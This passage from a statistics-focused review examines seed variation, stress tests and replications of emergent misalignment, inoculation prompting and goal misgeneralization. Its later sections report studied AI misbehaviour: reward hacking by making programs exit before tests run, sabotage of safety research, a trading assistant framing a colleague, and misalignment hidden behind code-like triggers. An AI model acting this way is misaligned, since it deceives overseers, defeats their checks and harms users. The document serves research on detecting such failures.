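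Small changes in the input can matter just as much. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword harmful requests without changing their meaning. They estimated that the model Phi-4 had about a five-in-a-trillion chance of answering one request harmfully, but a 0.15% chance for one of its 25 rewordings.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several kinds of method for estimating how often random text would lead a model to predict a particular word. Searching for hard inputs often found none for the rarest words and gave an estimate of zero. Another method divided the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, turning n observations into n² artificial ones. It avoided zeros but overestimated the rarest probabilities, because the two parts are not really independent.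 Splitting came closest to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from word to word.

The best method therefore depends on whether underestimates or overestimates are worse. When Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method did better than splitting. Their models had only one to four layers, and even the reference values were uncertain, because at a probability of one in a billion, more than four billion samples produced only about four hits.

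### One trained model at a time

All these methods estimate how often one finished model fails. Yang and colleagues state that the model's parameters stay fixed throughout. Even an accurate estimate of one failure in a billion episodes therefore does not reduce uncertainty about what the next training run will produce. In the earlier hypothetical experiment, a perfect estimate for any of the four good treated agents would have given no warning of the bad one.

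The methods also do not transfer easily to training runs. Importance sampling would require seeds that are more likely to produce bad agents, but seeds with nearby numbers are no more alike than any others, so the numbers can't guide a search for them. Splitting is more promising in principle. An experimenter could copy partly trained agents that seem to be learning the proxy goal, continue training each copy with new random choices, and weight the results to account for the copying.

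This would work only if an agent's behavior halfway through training predicted its final goal. Early corner-seeking would have been a poor predictor in Elliott and colleagues' grid, because many agents later stopped seeking the corner.

### Where to draw the line

A failure rate also depends on how the experimenter defines failure, and the choice of definition often changes the rate by more than the sampling error. Liu and colleagues used a toxicity score with a cut-off of 5. Lowering the cut-off to 3 raised the rate for one story opening from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. Cooper and colleagues found that Olmo 2 32B could reproduce 1.42% of a sample of Wikipedia passages word for word, and 2.57% with small differences allowed.

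The cut-off can reverse a comparison between training procedures. In the first section's example, a cut-off of 50% makes intervention A look worse than standard training, because it produced the only agent above 50%. A cut-off of 20% makes it look better, because all five standard agents count as misgeneralizing, compared with three from intervention A.

A high cut-off also misses failures that are rare in each agent but spread across many agents. If each of 1,000 agents runs past the coin in 1% of levels, no agent counts as misgeneralizing, but about ten failures are expected each time all the agents play one level. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, where the chance of at least one harmful answer across many queries could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

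Failures vary in severity. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase, which leaves people worse off than having no robot but isn't a catastrophe. A group that cares about severe failures may want a strict cut-off for what counts as a failure, but it will then see fewer failures and need more runs. It could use a looser cut-off to get more data, but only if mild failures become less common when severe ones do.

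Labeling errors matter more as the true rate falls. Suppose an intervention cuts the true share of misgeneralizing runs from 2% to 0.2%, but the test wrongly labels one good agent in 100 as bad. The measured shares will be about 3% and 1.2%. The tenfold reduction then looks less than threefold, and detecting it takes roughly twice as many runs as it would with perfect labels. Running each apparently failed agent again on new levels would remove most of these false alarms with little extra work.

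Changing the cut-off after sampling can also make an estimate for a single language model inaccurate, depending on the method. When Liu and colleagues reused samples drawn for a cut-off of 5 to estimate the rate at 3, their best versions were within about 2% of the reference value. Angell and colleagues' method, which had concentrated on the most toxic stories, was 58% off.

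## Stress tests across models with equal ordinary accuracy

If good and bad agents earn the same score on ordinary tests, those scores cannot show which agents have failed, whatever threshold the experimenter sets for failure. In CoinRun, an agent that seeks the coin and one that only runs right both do well as long as the coin is at the end of the level. Researchers have found the same problem in image recognition, medicine and language. They study it by training many models that score alike on ordinary tests and then comparing them on harder ones.

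### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary held-out data. The pipeline is the whole process that turns training data into a finished model. Let R(f) be the average error of model f on new data from the same source as the training data, and let R_min be the lowest error the pipeline can reach. The set of equally good models is then roughly

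F* = {f : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

for some small tolerance ε. The models in F* may behave very differently on other data. If the pipeline is sensitive only to ordinary error, arbitrary choices such as the random seed decide which of them it returns.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model that has a transmission rate β and an average duration of infection D. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. Suppose infections grow at 0.25 per day. A β of 0.35 with a D of 10 days fits the data, and so does a β of 0.75 with a D of 2 days. But about 36% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 6% with the second. In the researchers' simulation, the fitting program's starting value of D determined which forecast it produced.

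Some failures outside the training data don't come from underspecification. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a classifier trained on photographs of these lesions gains accuracy by using the ink. Every retrained copy would probably have the same defect, and removing it would lower accuracy on the training source. In an underspecified problem, a model with the desired behavior is already in F*, but the pipeline doesn't reliably select it. CoinRun is a problem of this kind, because seeking the coin would not have lowered the agent's training reward.

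An intervention on an underspecified pipeline adds a criterion for choosing among equally good models, so it need not reduce ordinary performance. In a preliminary example, D'Amour and colleagues found that a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records relied partly on the time of day. A version trained without the time of day was just as accurate on ordinary data.

### Kinds of stress test

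A stress test probes a behavior that ordinary held-out data do not check. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds.

A stratified evaluation splits the ordinary test data into groups and compares scores across them, such as a skin-condition classifier's accuracy on each skin type. In CoinRun, an experimenter could separate levels with many enemies from levels with few.

A shifted evaluation measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Examples of such data are photographs with simulated snow and, for CoinRun agents, levels with randomly placed coins.

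A contrastive evaluation changes one thing about a single example and checks whether the output changes as it should. An experimenter could give an agent the same CoinRun level twice, once with the coin at the end and once with the coin on a ledge behind the start. The agent's route should change if it learned to seek the coin, but not if it learned to run right. Since the rest of the level stays the same, the experimenter is less likely to confuse a wrong goal with a harder level than in a shifted evaluation.

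D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification by retraining a model many times with small changes, usually only a new random seed. They confirm that the retrained models score nearly the same on ordinary data, then run the stress tests. They check whether the stress-test scores vary widely, whether ordinary scores predict that variation, and whether it reflects systematic differences between the models or only noise in the test.

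### Corrupted photographs

In one case study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large.

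A bigger model, pretrained on a much larger image collection, did better on average but still varied between copies. Thirty fine-tuned copies averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. On photographs with altered contrast, they averaged 46.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

Some of the spread in accuracy between models is due to chance in the choice of test images. D'Amour and colleagues checked for this on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, by comparing the observed spread with the spread expected if errors fell on the copies at random. For ResNet-50, they found no evidence of real differences between copies on the ordinary test (p = 0.20), but they did on ObjectNet (p = 0.002).

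### A hundred copies of BERT

In the best-known result of this kind, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

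The researchers then tested the models on sentences where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model that looks only for shared words will conclude that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% (guessing would score 50%) and a standard deviation of 17 points.

Every copy scored between 0% and 4% on sentences in the passive voice. Whether a copy learned to handle swapped subjects and objects depended on the seed, but no copy learned to handle passives. An experimenter who looked only at the spread in scores would have missed the failure on passives.

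Earlier studies had found similar variation, but mostly on artificial tasks with training sets that left out certain kinds of examples. McCoy and colleagues showed that this variation also occurs with ordinary language data.

D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment by also repeating the pretraining. They pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. Ordinary accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. Its rank correlation with accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' shortcut sentences was only 0.07 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.27). Its strongest correlation, about 0.4, was with accuracy on a test that added spelling errors. The copy with the best ordinary accuracy would therefore not usually have been the best on the stress tests. Scores also differed systematically between the five pretrained models, despite identical fine-tuning procedures.

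### Weak correlations between stress tests

The stress tests did not predict one another well either. Across the 100 copies, accuracy on the shortcut sentences had correlations of −0.1 to 0.2 with accuracy on each of 11 other tests. Some pairs had higher correlations, at 0.4 to 0.5 between tests with added negations and tests with added overlapping words, and 0.8 between two versions of the spelling test.

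If 80% of agents pass each of four stress tests, and the results are independent, only 41% of agents pass all four. An intervention that teaches agents to collect a randomly placed coin may therefore not help them on levels with two coins or a coin of another color. A report of reduced goal misgeneralization on one shifted test is evidence about that shift and little else. An intervention study would need to test agents as broadly as Brown and Young did, who tested their maze agents on 276 object pairs.

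### Ordinary accuracy as a guide

One objection is that models that do better on ordinary data usually do better on other data too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong correlation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data across several kinds of image data and different architectures, settings and training lengths. The correlation was weaker in some cases, including on some artificially corrupted images and a tissue classification task.

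This is consistent with the case studies. Miller and colleagues compared models over a range of ordinary accuracies wide enough to show a general trend. D'Amour and colleagues compared models whose ordinary accuracies were within about a tenth of a point of one another, and a trend that is strong across the whole range can leave most of the differences between such close models unexplained.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the correlation can also become negative when noisy training data is combined with irrelevant features, and that shortcut features can have the same effect. A proxy goal is much like a shortcut, so there is little reason to assume that the more skillful agent has the better goal.

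### Later evidence

Newer studies have looked for this variation in larger models and in repeated pretraining. The results are mixed.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten pretraining runs of a language model at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had shown sudden spikes in training loss. But two runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers. Their agreement score was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The benchmarks were ordinary ones, so the study is reassuring about average ability and says little about stress tests.

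*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used five of the seeds at each size to measure how similar the models' word predictions were. Between training steps 256 and 2,000, models with different seeds became less alike even as each became more accurate. Larger models later grew more alike again, while the smallest ended about as different as they had begun. Larger models may therefore vary less between seeds, but predictions for rare words remained much less consistent than those for common ones.

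In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned one speech recognition model with six seeds. Error rates differed across the seeds by only 0.04 percentage points on ordinary held-out recordings, but by 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings used as a stress test. The seed with the best ordinary score was the worst on the other collection.

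They also tested every combination of three seeds and three settings for how strongly the model compresses audio. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in one measure of unequal accuracy between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. For gender and age, compression accounted for most of the variation. With about twice as much training data, from more varied recordings, the seed usually mattered less than compression. An experimenter could use the same design to compare the effect of an intervention with the effect of the seed.

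### 266 models matched on pretraining loss

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small language models that differed only in their pretraining seed. The models learned from statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but were never given the cities' coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the stress test combined cities from both.

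To match the models, the researchers fine-tuned 266 of them from the point in pretraining where each model's loss (a measure of error) on held-out data first reached 0.960, within 0.005. Accuracy on the stress test still ranged from 7.8% to 45.3%, with a median of 15.1%. Only 53 of the 266 models scored above 20.5%, a threshold just above the best score among models whose pretraining had never included the two groups of cities together.

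Choosing models by pretraining loss would not have helped much. Of the 278 models at the end of pretraining, 15 later scored 30% or more on the stress test. The 10% of models with the lowest loss included two of these 15, about as many as random choice would give.

In a separate experiment, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each and attributed 89.9% of the variance in stress-test accuracy to the pretraining seed. They had picked the seven to range from the worst to the best, which exaggerates the differences between pretrained models. With 43 models chosen at random and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the share was 73.6%, which is a better estimate for a typical model. By the design-effect formula, those 430 fine-tuned models provide about as much information as 56 independent ones.

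Yang and Park also showed that the difference between the models is internal and not just luck on the test. When they trained two poor models to match the internal activity of a good one, accuracy on the stress test rose from less than 10% to about 28%. Training the same models to match the good model's outputs did not help. The poor models gave wrong answers rather than skillfully pursuing a different goal, so the study is evidence about how much pretraining leaves undetermined, not about how often goal misgeneralization occurs.

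### Comparing two models with one run each

Seed variation also raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculated by how much for medical imaging. They started from an existing formula for the probability that the better-scoring of two methods is really the worse one. Its standard error covers only the choice of test images. They added the variance between seeds for each method, δ²:

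SE² = SE²_test + δ²_A + δ²_B

Reproducibility studies had found standard deviations between seeds of 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, and Sanchez and colleagues used 1 point. The table uses their formula and their values for the spread between test images for the task of outlining organs or tumors. It gives the smallest difference between two methods at which the chance of ranking them in the wrong order falls below 5%.

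| Test images | Without seed variation | With a seed standard deviation of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |

More test images cannot bring the right-hand column below about 2.3 points, which is 1.645 × √2 × 1. Averaging ten training runs per method would lower that floor to about 0.7 points. These are simulations, and Sanchez and colleagues warn that they may overstate the problem for large test sets, because seed variation was estimated on small ones.

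The threshold is much higher for stress tests because their results vary more between seeds. McCoy and colleagues found a standard deviation of 17 points on swapped sentences, so two individual models would have to differ by about 40 points to reach it.

### A procedure for testing an intervention

These studies compared copies made by one pipeline. A group testing an intervention against goal misgeneralization has two pipelines to compare, and can proceed as follows:

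1. Before training, choose the ordinary test, the range of ordinary scores that will count as equal, the stress tests, and the cut-off for calling an agent misgeneralizing.
2. Train many agents with the intervention and many without it, each with a new seed. If the agents start from a pretrained model, use several pretrained models.
3. Score every agent on ordinary levels and mark those within the chosen range.
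4. Run the same stress tests on every agent, with enough levels that luck in testing is small compared with the differences between agents.
5. For each stress test, compare the two groups' means, standard deviations, worst agents and misgeneralizing shares. Do this for all agents and again for the marked ones.

The range in the first step should be no narrower than the noise in the ordinary test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation of true error was only 0.21 points. Test noise made up more than 90% of the variance, so keeping only runs within 0.1 points of one another would mostly have matched runs on noise. For the larger model, most of the variance came from real differences between runs, and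 a narrow range would have made more sense.

Comparing the spread of scores between agents takes more runs than people tend to expect. If scores are roughly normal, a study needs about 18 runs per group to detect a halving of the standard deviation with 80% power, and about 96 to detect a 25% reduction.

### A better mean with the same spread

In an invented example, a group trains 20 CoinRun agents in the standard way and 20 with an intervention. All 40 collect the coin in 94% to 97% of ordinary levels, which is within the chosen range. The stress test is 1,000 levels with the coin in a random place that an agent that only runs right cannot reach by accident. The table shows how many agents had each success rate, rounded to the nearest of five values.

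| Levels in which the agent got the coin | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 37% | 25 points |
| With the intervention | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 62% | 26 points |

The mean is 25 points higher with the intervention, and the 95% interval is about 9 to 41 points. This is good evidence that the intervention helps on average. The number of agents that got the coin in fewer than half the levels also fell, from 12 of 20 to 4 of 20.

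The intervention made coin-seeking more common, but the standard deviation did not fall. Ordinary training performance still does not determine the agent's goal, which depends largely on the seed. Two of the treated agents got the coin in only about 10% of levels, no better than the worst standard agents. The 95% interval for the share of treated agents that get the coin less than half the time is about 8% to 42%, so a developer who trains once with the intervention still takes a considerable risk of getting such an agent.

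The data do not prove that the spread stayed the same, either. A standard calculation that assumes normally distributed scores gives a range of about 0.7 to 1.7 for the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the intervention could have reduced the spread by a third or increased it considerably.

The standard deviation could also fall even if the seed matters as much as before, because success rates cannot exceed 100% and agents have less room to differ as the mean approaches that limit. The success rates of the worst agents and the share of agents that misgeneralize are easier to interpret than the standard deviation alone.

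### How matching can bias the comparison

Matching agents on ordinary performance keeps an unskilled agent from being counted as one with the wrong goal. But if the intervention affects ordinary performance, keeping only the agents that do well can create a difference between the groups that the intervention did not cause.

Suppose half of all training runs produce agents that learn early to recognize the coin. Of these, 60% end up seeking it, compared with 20% of the rest. Suppose also that an intervention has no effect on any agent's goal but makes training harder, so that only agents from the first half still reach the required ordinary score. Without the intervention, both halves reach that score and 40% of the matched agents seek the coin. With it, 60% do. The intervention appears to have raised coin-seeking by 20 points, although it has only removed some agents from the comparison.

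*Post-treatment problems* (2025) gives the general explanation, using a community policing program as an example. Comparing only the communities that put the program into practice can bias the estimated effect, because whether a community does so can depend on both the program and unmeasured features that also affect crime. Selecting communities on such a variable, called a collider, links the program to those features.

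One remedy is to compare only the runs that would have passed both with and without the intervention. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) discusses estimates for such groups, called principal strata. But nobody sees the same run under both conditions. The textbook's methods assume that background variables account for the differences between groups, and a training run has few useful ones before it starts.

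A simpler safeguard is to make the comparison of all trained agents the main result. Researchers can classify each agent as seeking the coin, skillfully ignoring it, or having lost its skill. In the example, this would show 40% coin-seekers in both groups if the agents that fail the ordinary test still make recognizable attempts to get the coin. Researchers should also report how many agents in each group passed the ordinary test. If nearly all passed, matching can have little effect. If many more treated agents failed, the matched comparison deserves little weight.

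Comparing agents at the same point in learning, as Yang and Park did, avoids discarding most runs but has a similar weakness. Their models took between 230,000 and 656,000 training steps to reach the chosen loss, and the faster ones generalized somewhat better. If an intervention slowed learning, the treated agents would have trained longer than the controls by the time they were compared, and in some environments extra training alone changes which goal an agent pursues.

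### Models that new seeds do not reach

D'Amour and colleagues write that their method underestimates underspecification because in most cases they varied only the seed. They expect that they would find far more equally good models if they also varied the network's design, the learning rate, the data representation, and other choices that may leave ordinary accuracy unchanged.

Nearly every standard CoinRun agent runs to the right, so retraining with 100 seeds would show little variation. Yet ordinary levels do not determine the goal, since an agent that seeks the coin would do just as well on them. Low variation between seeds is therefore weak evidence that a pipeline is well specified, and an intervention that makes agents consistent across seeds may still fail when another team uses a different network.

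A more demanding study can deliberately build alternative models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models by choosing different genetic variants to represent each cluster of variants that tend to occur together. The models predicted eye pressure about equally well for British participants, but their accuracy varied far more for non-British participants, and the rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.135. An equivalent study of an intervention on agents would vary the network size, learning rate and length of training along with the seed, in the same way for the treated and control groups.

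Even then, a stress test finds only the kinds of failure its designers thought to test for. A group that moves the coin, changes its color and adds a second one will not learn what its agents do when a level has no coin.

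## Interventions on language models and attempts to replicate them

The best-studied failure of this general kind in language models is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. When they asked the model about other subjects, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reported in *Conditional misalignment* that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% for ordinary prompts and 65% for prompts that resembled a coding task.

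Emergent misalignment resembles goal misgeneralization because the training examples fit more than one disposition. A model trained to write insecure code may learn only that habit, or it may learn to act maliciously toward users in general, and it stays fluent either way.

In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the agent learned something else that happened to earn it. In emergent misalignment, training instead rewards behavior that nobody would want from the finished model, and the bad behavior spreads surprisingly far. There is also usually no single proxy goal to count, so experimenters ask the model a set of questions, have another language model score each answer, and report the percentage of answers that score below a cut-off.

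Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that these percentages depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off, and can count lost ability as misalignment. Experiments on emergent misalignment are therefore only indirect evidence about goal misgeneralization. But the data have the same statistical structure, because each fine-tuning run produces one model, which answers hundreds of questions.

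### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Emergent misalignment can also start from reward hacking, earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes some tests might make the program exit before the tests run. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that models that learned such tricks in coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

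Their most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting. The training prompt includes an instruction that presents the unwanted behavior as acceptable, for instance by stating that the only goal is to pass the tests. The model still learns to cheat, but because the instruction already accounts for the cheating, training is less likely to make the model malicious in general. The developers leave the instruction out when they evaluate or release the model.

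According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has begun training its Claude models with it. The percentage does not show how often another training run would still produce a misaligned model.

Anthropic notes that training for more epochs (full passes through the data) sometimes weakens the effect of inoculation prompting, and that it can be hard to predict which prompts will work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) compares inoculation prompting with penalties for detected cheating in a small model, Qwen3-4B, and lists variability across training runs among the main difficulties. The best interventions in that study produced no significant increase in reward hacking, but this does not show that there was no increase.

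### Two seeds per model

In March 2026 a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a replication using two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. In one setting, the prompt described the available hacks. In another, the training prompt did not mention the hacks, but the team first trained the models on synthetic documents that described them. Another model wrote these documents to look like ordinary articles, papers and blog posts from the web. The team trained each model with two seeds in this second setting.

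The models usually learned to hack, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. Both Olmo models learned to hack from the documents alone, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The two runs of the smaller Olmo model had similar average misalignment, 12.8% and 10.0%, but differed on one of the tests in that average. In that test, a model acting as a trading assistant can frame a human colleague for breaking the law. One run did so 65% of the time and the other 39%.

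The team tested inoculation prompting by training the smaller Olmo model six times, each time with a different instruction about hacking (or none). On two tests, misalignment was highest with prompts that permitted hacking, the reverse of Anthropic's result. Replying to a reader, the researchers agreed that the low misalignment rates and fairly wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

They were right to be cautious, and the error bars probably understate the uncertainty. Each instruction had only one run, so a difference between two instructions could come from the random seed alone. Two runs with identical settings had differed by 26 points on the trading test.

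The low rates of misalignment also make the reduction hard to test. In the prompted setting, even the runs that the team singled out as the most misaligned averaged only about 4% to 6%. If inoculation cut a 4% rate by 75%, to 1%, detecting that drop with 80% power would take about 420 answers from each model, and the result would still apply only to those two models. This replication therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the 75% to 90% reduction.

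### Four runs against five

Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result in *Shallow Beliefs*, with more runs per condition. They trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. In the prompted setting, they ran this training five times per condition. They scored each model's misalignment as the average of ten measures, eight of which came from simulated conversations where another model tried to provoke bad behavior.

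Models that learned to cheat without any remedy became more misaligned, while those given an inoculation prompt as they learned to cheat scored about the same as models that had never learned to. This supports the finding of MacDiarmid and colleagues with a different model, tasks and code.

Jose and Stastny also asked whether developers could inoculate a model in advance, so that the protection would survive later training outside their control. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents describing reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model's responses then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, the model was more misaligned than models given no remedy.

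Jose and Stastny analyze the same scores differently in their main chart and their appendix. The chart's error bars come from pooling the evaluation scores of all the runs in a condition, which is pseudoreplication. They state that this can underestimate the variation between runs, so in the appendix they reduce each run to one score, resample the runs, and plot every run as a dot.

The four document-trained runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 and the five runs without a remedy between 0.25 and 0.36, so every document-trained run was worse than every run without a remedy. An exact permutation test gave p = 0.008, the smallest value possible when comparing four runs with five. The comparison with inoculation-prompted runs gave the same p-value. When Jose and Stastny left out one test on which the documents had raised misalignment even before the model learned to cheat, the two p-values rose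 to 0.016 and 0.024.

The appendix intervals are much better than the pooled ones, although percentile bootstrap intervals are usually too narrow with four or five runs. A rough check using the ranges and Student's t gives a 95% interval around the mean of at least ±0.12 for the document-trained runs and at least ±0.05 for the runs without a remedy. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

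The permutation tests cover only the comparisons that involve synthetic documents. Jose and Stastny report no test of inoculation prompting against no remedy, the comparison that would bear most directly on Anthropic's claim. Readers can still make that comparison from the plotted dots, and if all five inoculated runs scored below all five untreated ones, the exact p-value would again be 0.008. Their other claim, that inoculated models behaved about as well as models that never cheated, would need an equivalence test.

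Another weakness in the evidence that synthetic documents fail is that the four runs appear to start from a single document-trained model. If so, they measure variation from the later training but not from the document training, which was the intervention. A second model trained on the same documents with a new seed might have generalized differently. In Yang and Park's city experiment, the pretraining seed mattered far more than the fine-tuning seed.

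Comparing only the models that learned to cheat may also understate the practical risk of training on the documents. Almost every document-trained run learned to cheat within 10 to 15 training steps. Some runs in the prompted setting never learned to cheat, and their misalignment did not rise. A developer's chance of getting a misaligned model depends on both how often runs learn to cheat and how badly they behave afterward.

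### One fine-tuning recipe on 12 models

The other major replication effort concerns the original finding about insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds for all but one model. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They measured the effect of insecure code as the drop in average score compared with secure code.

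The table shows six of the models. An asterisk marks an effect with p < 0.05.

| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed | Classification by Schreiber and Goldstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06* | +4.42* | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02* | +1.21* | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 | +2.06* | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 | +2.29* | Inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 | +1.00* | Inconsistent |
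| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 | −0.37* | None |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is far from universal, since only 2 of the 12 models showed it with both seeds. But all three models labeled "inconsistent" became more misaligned with both seeds. They were labeled inconsistent because one p-value was below 0.05 and the other above it, which makes the seeds look more contradictory than they were. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, narrowly missed the significance threshold with its first seed (p = 0.051).

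Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is a better example of disagreement between seeds. Training on insecure code made it slightly worse with one seed and slightly better with the other, and the improvement was statistically significant. The p-values are based on a model's completions as the observations, so they apply to one pair of trained models, not to the training procedure, and don't show whether another seed would reverse the result.

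For the 11 models with two seeds, the differences between paired results give a rough estimate of the seed effect, a standard deviation of about 0.5 points between runs. This includes chance variation in the completions. Half of the 12 models had an average effect smaller than that. With only two seeds, a model whose runs show significant misalignment half the time would count as consistent in a quarter of experiments and as unaffected in another quarter.

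Schreiber and Goldstein also propose stopping training early as a remedy. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the insecure-coding task.

This definition of a safe copy is too generous. An effect can fail to reach significance because it is small or because the test has too few completions, so testing with fewer completions would classify more copies as safe. The stopping point also varied with the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe copy came at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. A developer who applied the first run's stopping point to the second would have stopped after misalignment had appeared. Early stopping is therefore more convincing when each run is tested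 during training than when the stopping point is fixed in advance.

### How much the seed changes other scores

Two studies that measured different behavior suggest how large seed effects can be. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data and measured how often the models then complied with 440 unsafe requests. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset.

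In the most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data for four epochs had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Random variation in the answers would explain only part of this gap, since with 440 requests and a rate near 0.78, it would typically spread the scores of five identical models over less than 5 points. If a study compared one run with a safety measure to one run without it, a gap this large could be mistaken for the measure's effect.

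Fine-tuning still raised harmfulness substantially for every combination of model and dataset, so a single run would have shown the direction of this broader finding correctly. Comparisons of smaller effects were less reliable. Choosing words more randomly raised average harmfulness for one of the two models, but results overlapped so much across seeds that a single run could have shown no increase.

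In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) measured how much the seed changes accuracy in a much larger model. After weeks of comparing ways to fine-tune a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, they retrained one version with three seeds and got accuracy scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain, and they withdrew five conclusions.

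They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per arm to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect. These seed counts are uncertain because the standard deviation, 4.4 points, was estimated from only three runs and has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Variation in accuracy across seeds doesn't show how much misalignment varies, because some behaviors change with the seed much more than others. All three models reasoned in Greek almost all the time, and the typical length of their reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words, but the share of answers that ignored the requested format was 10%, 41% and 3%. Researchers therefore have to estimate run-to-run variance for the misalignment score they intend to report.

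### Clean results that hide a trigger

Training with more seeds reduces the risk of being misled by a lucky run, but it can't reveal a failure that the test never triggers. Dubiński and colleagues tested another proposed remedy, diluting bad data, by fine-tuning models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They trained three models for most mixtures and six for some.

With the remedy, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. When the researchers added an instruction to format each answer as Python code, which resembled the training data, the rate was 22.3% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for those trained on 90%. The near-zero result held across the runs, but only for prompts that did not look like code.

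They call this conditional misalignment. It also appeared in seven GPT-4.1 models they trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching purposes. These models were almost never misaligned on the standard questions, but when the prompt mentioned preparing class materials, the average rate of misalignment rose to 7.1%. GPT-4o models trained on the same data showed almost no such effect.

Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with an instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. When tested without an instruction, the models behaved much better than models trained without inoculation. But harmless instructions, such as to be a truth-seeking AI, brought the misalignment back. Neither the original model nor models trained on secure code reacted this way.

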